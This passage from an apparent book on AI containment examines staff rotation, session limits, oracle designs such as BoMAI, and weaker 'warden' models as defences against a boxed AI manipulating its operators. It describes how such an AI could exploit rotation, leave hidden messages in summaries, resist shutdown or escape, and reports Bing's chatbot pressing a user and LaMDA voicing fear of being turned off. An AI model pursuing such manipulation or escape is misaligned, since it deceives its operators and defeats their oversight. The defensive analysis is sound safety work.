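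*Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999) tested the policy in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, appeared in 2004, and several later experiments adapted its design. Bribery differs from manipulation because both parties usually know what they are doing, but it is a fairly good model of how Matt drew in Palmer at Clinton by trading favours.

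### The game

One student plays a firm and another plays a public official, although the instructions call them only player 1 and player 2 and never mention bribery. The firm begins each round by deciding whether to offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, an invented currency that the students later exchange for real money. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, even if the official turns it down. If the official accepts, the firm pays what it offered and the official receives three times as much. The pair then face a 0.3% chance of discovery, in which case both leave the game and lose everything they have earned in it.

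Finally, the official chooses between an honest decision and one that favours the firm but costs each of the other 16 people in the session 3 talers. She can choose either, whether or not she has taken a bribe.

| | Honest decision | Favour to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| Official accepts a bribe of 6 | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

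A firm that pays a bribe takes a risk, because once the official has accepted 6 talers, she earns 54 by deciding honestly and only 48 by doing the favour. If two purely selfish players met once, the official would keep the money and decide honestly, so the firm would offer nothing.

In the fixed-pair condition, 18 pairs played all 30 rounds together, so an official who did the favour could hope for another bribe in the next round. In the rotation condition, a computer re-paired 54 other students every round, and they never learned who their partners were. Abbink took the fixed-pair results from an earlier experiment he ran with two colleagues, so he didn't assign students to the two conditions at random.

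Rotation lowered the average bribe offer by 44%, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers per round. Officials did the harmful favour in 43.3% of rounds with fixed pairs and in 14.3% with rotation, a fall of two-thirds. They rejected bribes about as often in both conditions, but with rotation they more often took the money without doing the favour.

Preventing two-thirds of harmful decisions would be an excellent result for an anti-corruption office, but a laboratory has to worry about the first harmful decision. If each round carried the same independent chance of a harmful decision, at least one would be more likely than not by the second round with fixed pairs and by the fifth with rotation.

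### Trust on both sides

Rotation works by preventing the trust that an exchange of favours needs. The official can't expect the same firm to reward her next time. The firm has no experience of the official and knows she has little reason to keep her side of the bargain.

Later experiments had more consistent results for officials than for firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. German firms offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms didn't cut back significantly. According to U4's summary, Bühren attributes the Chinese result to guanxi, the strong ties of reciprocity and trust in Chinese business life, which may lead a firm to expect something in return even from an official it has never met.

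*The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2019) studied officials who had committed to returning any bribe they took. Rotation didn't reduce the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Anti-corruption policies in the lab* (2015), a Czech experiment, found a similar pattern.

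Another Czech experiment, *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014), contradicted Abbink. Its players bribed less without rotation, and the number of rounds between rotations made no difference. The Czech research registry lists both experiments among miscellaneous results, so they deserve less weight than the journal articles. Still, the effect of rotation evidently depends on the details of the game.

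Some firms kept offering bribes, which is a bad sign for a laboratory. A bribe costs money and may be discovered, while an AI can make another friendly remark with almost no effort. The AI therefore has even less reason than a firm to stop trying, and most of the protection would have to come from the operators.

Replacing only some of the people may not be enough. Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, added a third player to the game. A firm reported its emissions, a verifier checked the report, and an official could spot-check it. Complete rotation made firms and verifiers significantly more truthful. Incomplete rotation had no such effect, and neither kind changed the officials' behaviour. A laboratory with two operators on each shift might want to replace them one at a time so that somebody always knows the job,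 but the operator who stays could then teach the newcomer which rules people ignore.

### Rotation at the border

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce because people hide bribes, and because governments often introduce rotation after a scandal, when everyone is already being more careful. Most of U4's examples come from customs services. Moldova's customs service reported that after it rotated 80% of the staff at its Cahul office in 2002, the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. In Kenya, about 70% of 107 customs workers surveyed agreed that rotation had improved revenue collection, but their opinions can't establish that it had.

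U4 also describes cases where rotation failed. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings when officials moved. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold criminal groups a secret schedule of where officials would be rotated.

Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, had much better data, from Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. The port's rules required software to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random, so that the customs brokers who filed the declarations couldn't choose their inspectors. Random assignment is more extreme than ordinary rotation but has the same purpose. The researchers looked for brokers and inspectors who met far more often than chance would allow, and concluded that 10% of declarations had been assigned in breach of the rule.

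Those declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. Inspectors who had worked at the port longer were more likely to take part. The researchers didn't observe any bribes directly, but they found it hard to explain the whole pattern without bribery.

Customs managers then handed the random assignment to an outside organisation, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. After a few months, customs IT staff got round this by withholding 7.2% of declarations from the outside organisation. A disproportionate number of these went to the inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before.

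A laboratory's rota would be just as tempting a target. An operator who enjoys working with the AI may volunteer for extra shifts or swap with a colleague, and each swap looks like ordinary helpfulness. Someone outside the team should therefore keep the rota and look into repeated swaps. Nobody should tell the AI which operator is next.

### An adversary that remembers

In a laboratory, rotation replaces the operator but not the AI. If the AI keeps its memory, it will soon have been there longer than any of its operators. It can use what it learned from earlier operators on each new one, such as which arguments worked, which requests nobody questioned and which colleagues dislike each other. If an operator returns after six months, the AI can resume the relationship.

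Even with rotation, Abbink's firms learned a little about officials in general. Among firms that had experienced at least one favour, he compared offers made after a favour with offers made after an honest decision. In fixed pairs, firms offered 3.43 talers more after a favour. With rotation they offered 1.20 talers more, and the difference was positive for 16 of 18 firms, although they couldn't know whether they would meet the same official again. The firms learned this from a single choice, whereas an AI would have months of conversation to learn from.

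Resetting the AI between operators removes this advantage, because each new operator faces an AI that hasn't practised on her colleagues. It also brings the laboratory closer to Abbink's conditions, in which the players had no shared history. But an operator may undo part of the reset by pasting in a summary of earlier work.

Rotation also doesn't protect against an argument that would convince a stranger. The gatekeepers who released the AI in the AI-box games had mostly talked to it for only a few hours, and they weren't hoping for favours in return.

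### A model of shared contact time

Whether rotation helps depends on how an operator's risk of giving in changes as she gets to know the AI. The following model is only an illustration. It comes from none of the studies above, and nobody has measured its parameters. Let the chance that one operator has given in after contact time t be

1 − exp(−(t/τ)^k)

The parameter τ (tau) is the contact time at which this chance reaches 63%. The exponent k describes how the risk changes over time. If k is greater than 1, the risk rises with each hour, as it would if the AI were slowly building a friendship. If k equals 1, every hour carries the same risk. If k is less than 1, the risk is highest in the first hours and keeps falling for as long as the operator resists.

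Now let n operators share a total contact time T equally, so that each spends T/n with the AI. One operator holds out with chance exp(−(T/(nτ))^k). If they resist independently, multiplying n of these together gives the chance that all of them hold out. The chance that at least one gives in is therefore

1 − exp(−n^(1−k)(T/τ)^k)

With T equal to τ, the results are as follows.

| Operators sharing the time | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0.5 |
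|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 39% | 63% | 76% |
| 5 | 18% | 63% | 89% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% | 96% |

Rotating operators helps only if the AI needs a long relationship with people to manipulate them. If it is best at manipulating people who have just met it, rotation regularly gives it new people to manipulate.

The evidence on k is mixed. Matt took months to win over Mitchell, which suggests a k above 1. But in the quiz with a paid persuader, Claude's lead shrank with each question, which looks more like a k below 1. An AI could make a quick attempt on each newcomer and a slow one on anyone who stays. Shorter tours make the slow attempts harder but allow more quick ones.

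Even when k is 2, rotation only delays a patient adversary. If each tour lasts a tenth of τ, an operator has about a 1% chance of giving in before she leaves. The AI's chance of success is then about 10% over ten tours and 63% over a hundred. Halving the length of the tours doubles the time the AI needs to reach the same chance.

Memory shortens the delay. If the AI learns enough from each operator to reduce τ by 10% for the next one, its chance of success over the first ten tours rises from about 10% to 27%. Resetting its memory would lower that chance again.

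### Ten chances to find the right person

Rotation also lets the AI search for the few operators who are easy to persuade. The model has left this out so far because it assumes all operators are alike. If one person in ten is easily swayed, a single randomly chosen operator has a 10% chance of being one of them, while a group of ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of including at least one.

This search effect can make k appear less than 1 even if each person's own risk never changes. Easily swayed operators give in early, so those who remain are mostly resistant. A laboratory that rotates them out at the end of their term is then replacing operators who have proved resistant with untested ones.

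The Toamasina case suggests that a few people can cause much of the harm. The port employed 16 inspectors on average, and in any half-year the two most corrupt accounted for 55% of the tax losses that Chalendard and colleagues attributed to the scheme. The brokers had to bribe someone to reach the inspectors they wanted, but a contained AI under a rotation policy could wait until the schedule assigned it an operator it could exploit.

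A laboratory can limit the AI's search for an easily swayed operator by rotating a small group instead of constantly bringing in new people. A group of three has a 27% chance of including at least one such operator, compared with 65% for a group of ten. But the same people keep returning, so they can resume their relationships with the AI. A small group therefore works best with a reset, which at least prevents the AI from recognising them.

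If departing operators keep their passwords or their half of a release code, every rotation adds to the number of people who could help let the AI out.

### What leaves with the operator

Rotation also removes knowledge, as it did during the American effort to rebuild Afghanistan, where tours typically lasted less than a year. According to *Staffing the Mission* (2024), a report by SIGAR, the US inspector general for the reconstruction, officials were already preparing to leave by the time they had found their bearings. They took critical information with them, and their successors repeated their mistakes. Sopko (2020), then the inspector general, called this an "annual lobotomy" in written testimony to Congress.

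Nobody can say how much of the failure in Afghanistan came from short tours, because many officials were also unqualified or poorly trained, and SIGAR doubted that even the best staff could have made up for a weak strategy.

The loss could be worse with a contained AI, because operators need experience to notice when something is odd. Suppose the AI asks a newcomer how the building's network is wired. She may take it for idle curiosity if she doesn't know that it asked two of her predecessors the same thing and that both refused to answer. She also won't notice a gradual change in the AI's manner, because she doesn't know how it usually behaves. If it has kept its memory, she may even ask it how the previous operator handled some routine task, in which case the AI would be training her.

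Outgoing operators should therefore leave a written record of what the AI asked for and what they refused. Such a record is safer than a general judgment of the AI's character, because an operator who has come to like the AI will probably pass on her trust as well as her knowledge. Someone who has never talked to the AI could check the record against the transcripts.

Rotation can also leave a go-between in place. U4 describes an economic model by Bayar in which rotation sometimes increases corruption, because intermediaries who never move make the new contacts and sell them to many clients. Bayar found that frequent enough rotation could discourage these intermediaries. In a laboratory, the equivalent might be a permanent shift manager who assures each new operator that the AI is harmless and that everyone lets sessions run over. The rotation should include this manager, even if he means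 no harm.

Rotation also adds the ordinary expense of training new operators, and few people may understand the system well enough to supervise it. Research that U4 cites found that employees moved sideways or against their will were more likely to be dissatisfied, and that those moved sideways were also more likely to quit than those moved with a promotion. A resentful former operator who knows how the containment works could be a security risk.

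Public bodies offer little guidance on how long a tour should be. Five years was the most common period in a study of border agencies in the European Union, while Ukraine planned to rotate the staff of ten mobile customs units every month. Five years is too long, since even a yearly change would have come too late for Mitchell. Monthly rotation would leave hardly any time to learn the job and would expose twelve people a year to the AI.

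## Session limits: Microsoft's Bing chatbot and earlier proposals

Even an operator who serves only a month has time for many long conversations with a contained AI. A session limit caps the length of each conversation, in minutes or turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Microsoft put such a limit on its Bing chatbot in February 2023, after long chats had gone wrong in public. Researchers had proposed much stricter limits a decade earlier, for more dangerous AI.

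### Questions instead of conversation

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined how people might safely use an oracle, a question-answering AI. They would forbid long, undirected conversations, which give the AI time to study people and try to manipulate them. Operators would ask narrow questions instead. In the strictest version, the oracle could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and the operators would reset it after each run.

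Each such answer is a choice among three, so it carries at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. A hundred answers therefore carry at most about 158 bits, roughly as much as twenty characters of ordinary computer text, which would make it hard for the AI to befriend anyone. But a single answer to a question such as "Should we connect the machine to the network?" can do harm, so limiting the answers works only if the laboratory also controls the questions.

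Armstrong and his co-authors didn't think these rules made an oracle safe. Even an oracle that could only flash yes or no on a blank screen would have some chance of influencing the questioner through its choice of answers, and they expected the danger to grow quickly as answers became more complex.

They also had doubts about resets. A clever enough AI with access to its own code might leave hidden messages for itself, or work out what had probably happened in earlier runs. If it found a weakness in an operator, it would have no reason to wait, because it would have to exploit the weakness before the run ended. Resets also make an AI less useful for long projects, unless the operators carry results over from one run to the next.

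A laboratory might be happy to accept the second of these problems, because a rushed attempt at manipulation is easier to recognise than one that follows six months of good behaviour. The laboratory can also shut down an AI sooner if it reveals itself early. These advantages depend on the attempt failing and somebody reading the log.

### Safe answers that add up

Answers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine a laboratory that trusts any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers. It has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so it asks one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the remaining 5. Although each half-answer was judged safe, nobody has checked whether the 1,024 combinations are safe.

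They recommend settling each answer before asking for the next. The laboratory would check the first oracle's half, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the second. Each oracle must also maximise only the reward for its next answer. If its reward depended on several questions, it could plan a series of answers that each looked safe but together led to its escape.

Short sessions have the same weakness. Even with only three permitted answers per question, ten questions allow 3^10 = 59,049 different sequences, and free text allows far more. A reviewer who approves each session separately might never see their combined effect.

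### The boxed myopic agent

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to design an AI that would gain nothing by getting out. They called it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. "Myopic" means it maximises only its reward in the current session.

The computer and a human operator share a sealed room with one door. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A session, which Cohen and colleagues call an episode, has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

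If an episode has m steps, numbered from 0, then at step j BoMAI chooses the action that maximises the expected value of

r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)

where r_j is the reward at step j. Nothing BoMAI does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then every reward in this sum is fixed. Persuading the operator to plug in a cable down the corridor would earn it nothing. Persuading him to leave early would cost it reward.

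Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. The computer stores the rewards in memory, and BoMAI might believe that its real reward is whatever number is stored there. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process, after he leaves, that changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does.

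To close the gap, they make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by a fixed factor below 1. A model that tracks events outside the room while the door is shut ought to need more cells than one that tracks only the room, so a severe enough penalty should eventually rule it out.

The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers from the start, which requires a set of models so large that no real computer could run the algorithm. It also assumes that every highly accurate model in which outside events could feed back into the episode's reward uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support this only loosely, by noting that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better programs on a public leaderboard. Finally, the proof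 assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

Under these conditions, BoMAI is "probably asymptotically unambitious". As the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The proof doesn't cover the episodes before it settles. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to plan there. A later paper on the design, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps the same room and still qualifies its result with "probably".

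BoMAI still has a reason to manipulate the operator inside the room, because he gives the rewards. It gains by convincing him, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they don't consider a wrong answer catastrophic. People who discover a wrong answer can return as a team, ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, and gradually become better judges.

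They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could demand a high reward and threaten to cause damage outside if it didn't get one. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves. That would work, but he also couldn't use anything BoMAI told him. A laboratory that built the machine to get answers will want to act on some of them, and the operator may not know which ones are harmful.

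The time limit contributes little to BoMAI's safety. Cohen and colleagues put it on the episode "just to ensure it does not last forever". The protection comes from BoMAI's objective, which covers nothing after the episode. A laboratory can't give an ordinary language model such an objective by ending its chats after five turns, and no one can yet verify that a trained model's objective is limited to the current session. For an ordinary language model, a session limit can only reduce the operator's exposure.

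### Two hours with Bing

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in February 2023. On 14 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for more than two hours. Roose (2023) published the transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*.

The chat began with ordinary questions about the chatbot's name and rules. Roose then asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. He pressed it to be unfiltered, and in its sixteenth reply the chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. About an hour in, it wrote that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. For much of the next hour, it told him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

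Roose did nothing that the chatbot urged him to do. He understood roughly how such models work and had deliberately pushed the chatbot outside its normal use, but he still had trouble sleeping afterwards. He could have closed the window, but he stayed for the second hour because he wanted to see whether it would return to being a search assistant. An operator might stay in a conversation out of curiosity just as readily as out of affection.

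Other testers had hostile exchanges with the chatbot. The WHYY article *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* describes one in which it compared a technology reporter named O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

Microsoft's post on the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The company explained that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the further a user tried to tease a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it moved from reality, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company might experiment with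 limiting conversation length.

These explanations fit the way the chatbot worked. For each reply, Bing's software sent the model the user's new message and the recent conversation. In a long chat, any strange replies the model had given became part of the input for its next reply. Ending the session and clearing that history removed them.

### The cap and its relaxation

On 17 February, the day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that users who reached the session limit would have to start a new topic, with the earlier context cleared. It also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

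Users complained anyway, and within five days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and promised to bring back longer chats. Digital Trends (2023) reported the March increase to 10 and 120. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* covered the next increase, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) covered the last two.

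| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Within five days | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Both limits grew sixfold in fifteen weeks. By the middle of March the session cap had passed the 15 questions at which Microsoft first saw trouble, and by June it was 30. A Microsoft executive said in March that steady progress on quality had given the company the confidence to allow more. That may well be true, but customers also wanted longer chats, and Microsoft had a commercial reason to allow them. A laboratory would face similar pressure if its researchers found a limit inconvenient.

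Microsoft introduced the cap to prevent "conversational drift", which *The new Bing* (2023), its April document on responsible AI, describes as replies that are repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone. The document doesn't present the cap as protection against persuasion.

Microsoft's account of the cap also includes no measurement of drift before and after. The company was already simulating conversations with Bing and using GPT-4 to label the harmful ones, so it could have run the same simulations with limits of 5, 15 and 30 turns. The figures it published in February show only how few users the cap would inconvenience. A drop in complaints would have been weak evidence that the cap reduced drift, because the company was changing the product every day.

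Roose's transcript gives a rough idea of the cap's effect. A limit of 5 turns would have ended his session just after he asked to see the chatbot's rules. Limits of 6, 10 or 15 would have ended it before the sixteenth reply, but a limit of 20 would not. However, he could have opened a new session and begun by asking about the shadow self.

A cap that prevents drift may do very little against persuasion. The AI in the Oxford trials changed people's opinions in conversations that typically lasted six turns, and Bing's strictest limit would have shortened those by only one turn.

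### Months with LaMDA

Bing's long chats mainly changed the chatbot's behaviour, but long contact with a chatbot at Google seems to have changed the tester. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, had the job of testing whether the chatbot LaMDA showed prejudice, for instance against particular religions, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). He spent months testing it, as Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* reports, and came to believe that it was sentient.

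His claim became public in June 2022 through Tiku's Washington Post article, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). Lemoine said his chats with LaMDA had persuaded him that it deserved to be treated as a sentient being, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). He had submitted transcripts of nine conversations to Google as evidence. In one, LaMDA said it was a person, discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off. Google replied that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it.

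According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Lemoine hired a lawyer to argue that LaMDA had a right to exist, and told a member of the House Judiciary Committee that he thought Google was acting unethically. Google treated this as a breach of confidentiality and placed him on leave. It later fired him.

There is no sign that LaMDA was pursuing a plan, and Lemoine didn't try to release it. But he openly broke his employer's rules, out of conscience, for the sake of a system he was supposed to be testing. An operator who believes he is protecting a person from harm might do much more than one who has taken a bribe.

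We can't tell from Lemoine's case whether months of conversation caused his belief. He may have been sympathetic from the beginning, in which case the extra time only gave him more transcripts to quote. Roose had rolled his eyes at Lemoine, but his own reaction after one evening suggests that a chatbot can affect a sceptic in much less time.

A cap of five turns might not have helped Lemoine much, since he could have returned every day. The older rule about narrow questions better suits his assignment, which was to test for religious prejudice. He could have asked a freshly reset copy of LaMDA the same fixed questions about each religion, and a colleague could have compared the answers. That test would have given him no obvious reason to discuss LaMDA's fears and rights.

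### What happens with longer use

Researchers have since run experiments on ordinary chatbot users over weeks of contact. None measures whether people break a rule for an AI, but some measure attachment, which could make an operator easier to manipulate.

The best known is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, about eleven per person per day.

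People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. Voice seemed to help at first compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

However, the trial didn't randomly assign the amount of use beyond the minimum. Heavy use may make people dependent, or people who are becoming lonely may turn to a chatbot more often. A laboratory can treat heavy voluntary use as a warning sign without knowing which explanation is right, for example when an operator regularly stays after finishing her task.

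A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), did set a fixed daily time. It assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. But people with a stronger desire for connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships more. Ten minutes a day may be fairly safe for most people but still affect a few.

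Users' attachment also depends on the AI's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted language models internally to make them seek a relationship with the user to different degrees. Across trials with 3,532 people, moderately relationship-seeking models produced more attachment than very cold or very intense ones. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological and social health. In a session of the same length, a merely pleasant AI might win more loyalty than Bing, whose declarations of love were easy to recognise as a malfunction.

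Long sessions can also weaken a model's own safeguards. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published no figures with this statement, so it doesn't help a laboratory choose a maximum number of turns. The risk of degradation is still a reason to limit sessions, even if the operator is impossible to manipulate.

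### Reminders required by law

Governments have begun to regulate long chatbot sessions, but so far more with reminders than with limits. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

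China has regulated human-like AI services since July 2026. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules that proposed reminding adults as well as children to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft also proposed that emotional-companionship services give users an easy way to leave and not obstruct those who try.

Both intervals are long compared with the conversations that have influenced people. Roose's chat and several AI-box games would have ended before California's first reminder, and conversations in the Oxford trials lasted only about 14 minutes. Lawmakers were concerned with loneliness, dependence and self-harm, so this isn't a criticism of the laws, but a laboratory shouldn't use the same intervals.

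A reminder also leaves the decision to stop with the person it is meant to protect. An operator already under the AI's influence may ignore it, perhaps because the AI has told her that it is close to an important result. Bing's cap avoided this problem because the software ended the session whatever the user wanted. If a laboratory allows extensions, somebody who hasn't read the conversation should decide whether to grant them.

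### Fifty turns a day

Limiting the length of each session doesn't limit the total number of turns. Under Bing's strictest rules, a user could still have ten full sessions a day. At that rate, an AI could make the 1,000 attempts in the earlier example in twenty working days. At the June limit of 300 turns a day, it would need less than four.

A laboratory would therefore also need to limit each operator's total contact, for example to forty hours over her whole tour. But if the work requires 400 hours of conversation, the laboratory then needs ten operators instead of one, which creates the same risk as rotation, that one of them will be easily swayed.

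The cap's effect also depends on whether the AI remembers earlier sessions. If it does, the limit only inserts pauses. The AI can resume an argument where it stopped, and the operator may have convinced herself of it in the meantime. But she may also have slept, spoken to a colleague and changed her mind, as SoundLogic did after releasing the AI in Tuxedage's game. A pause is most useful when the operator has to describe the session to someone else before the next one begins.

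Wiping the AI's memory removes only the AI's side of the relationship, because the operator still remembers the AI. Ten short sessions with one operator therefore don't provide the benefit that the rotation model gets from sharing slowly building contact among ten operators.

A reset can still expose the AI, because it erases the AI's memory of which requests the operator has refused. The AI will probably try something similar again, and an operator who hears the same odd request for the third time has good reason to report it.

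Notes passed between sessions can undo much of this protection. An operator working on a long problem will naturally ask for a summary at the end of one session to paste into the next, so the AI writes the text that the next session starts with. The summary may include a note that the operator prefers to skip the approval form, or a phrase that she doesn't recognise as a signal to another copy of the same model. Armstrong and O'Rourke described the same danger with their two 5-bit answers, but a page of text carries thousands of bits.

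The operator could write the notes in her own words and include only the results that the next session needs. That would probably remove hidden phrases, though she might still pass on a misleading conclusion. Her record of the AI's requests and her refusals should never go into the AI's next session.

Limits on conversation do not help when the answer itself influences events. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulate an oracle whose published predictions change a company's profits. The company makes 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 will make 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would do better to predict 10.5, because the company would then make 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. That single truthful answer would raise the profit by 75%.

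Their solution is to pay the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Before each question, a random event E may occur, with some small probability. If it does, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If it doesn't, the system shuts the oracle down with no reward, and only then may people read the answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

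where I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle can't tell whether people will read this particular answer, but it earns something only if they don't. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if nobody ever saw the prediction, so it gains nothing from influencing readers.

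Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because publishing them kept changing the profits. This inaccuracy is a drawback of an oracle with no incentive to influence its readers, but it would be acceptable for many questions.

The scheme works only for questions that an automatic system can later score. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, the laboratory must be ready to test the treatment whenever the AI's answer stays hidden. An operator who wants an explanation, a design or a computer program can't easily use the scheme. Even in a short session, she has to read text that an untrusted AI wrote for her, unless something else reads it first.

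## Screening by a weaker model: the warden experiment

A laboratory would trust a screening model to read the contained AI's messages partly because the model is weaker and so less able to carry out a plan of its own. That weakness may also stop it from recognising clever manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a model protects people from an AI with a hidden goal.

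The warden is a screening model that reads the whole conversation between a person and an AI adviser. After each of the adviser's messages, it either stays silent or sends the person a private note of two or three sentences suggesting what to do. The researchers instructed it to warn about clear manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt or pressure that grows after a refusal, and to ignore routine requests. It can't see the adviser's private reasoning, talk to the adviser or stop a message, and the person is free to disregard its notes.

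### Four decisions with an AI adviser

The experiment had 120 participants, recruited online. Each made four decisions with the help of an AI adviser, in chats of 9 to 11 turns. Two of each participant's four advisers, picked at random, had a hidden goal, and the other two were honest. One group had a warden throughout and the other had none. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the advisers, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was the warden.

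Participants made the dishonest adviser's preferred decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

| Decision | What the dishonest adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 |
| Which files a coding assistant may use | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 |
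| Which plan to present to a board | A bold plan with a worse expected result | 38 |
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 |

The fall for hiring was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 30 dishonest conversations per decision, so chance could explain why hiring did worse than the others.

Some participants would probably have chosen the bold plan or the weaker candidate without any persuasion. Everyone had an adviser, so the experiment can't show how many. If there were any, the 30.4% includes them, and the warden removed more than the 54% of the adviser's influence that the raw figures suggest.

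The decision about file access most resembles the problem a laboratory faces. The participant wanted a simple website, and the dishonest assistant made a series of small requests that led towards access to the home directory. In one case, the warden pointed out that a website project didn't need such broad access. An operator can likewise check whether a task needs the access a contained AI requests, without having to work out the AI's motives.

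The warden also made people warier of honest advisers. When the adviser was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. The loss was largest in hiring, where the warden often misclassified a fair comparison of the candidates as steering, and in investment, where it reinforced some people's wish to avoid the worst case. When an honest investment adviser recommended the best fund, one warden note labelled a question as leading and "designed to guide your response". With files, people usually offered something narrower instead of refusing, such as uploading a single document, which is a good result for a laboratory. In the board decision, the warden made people more likely to choose the better plan even when the adviser was honest.

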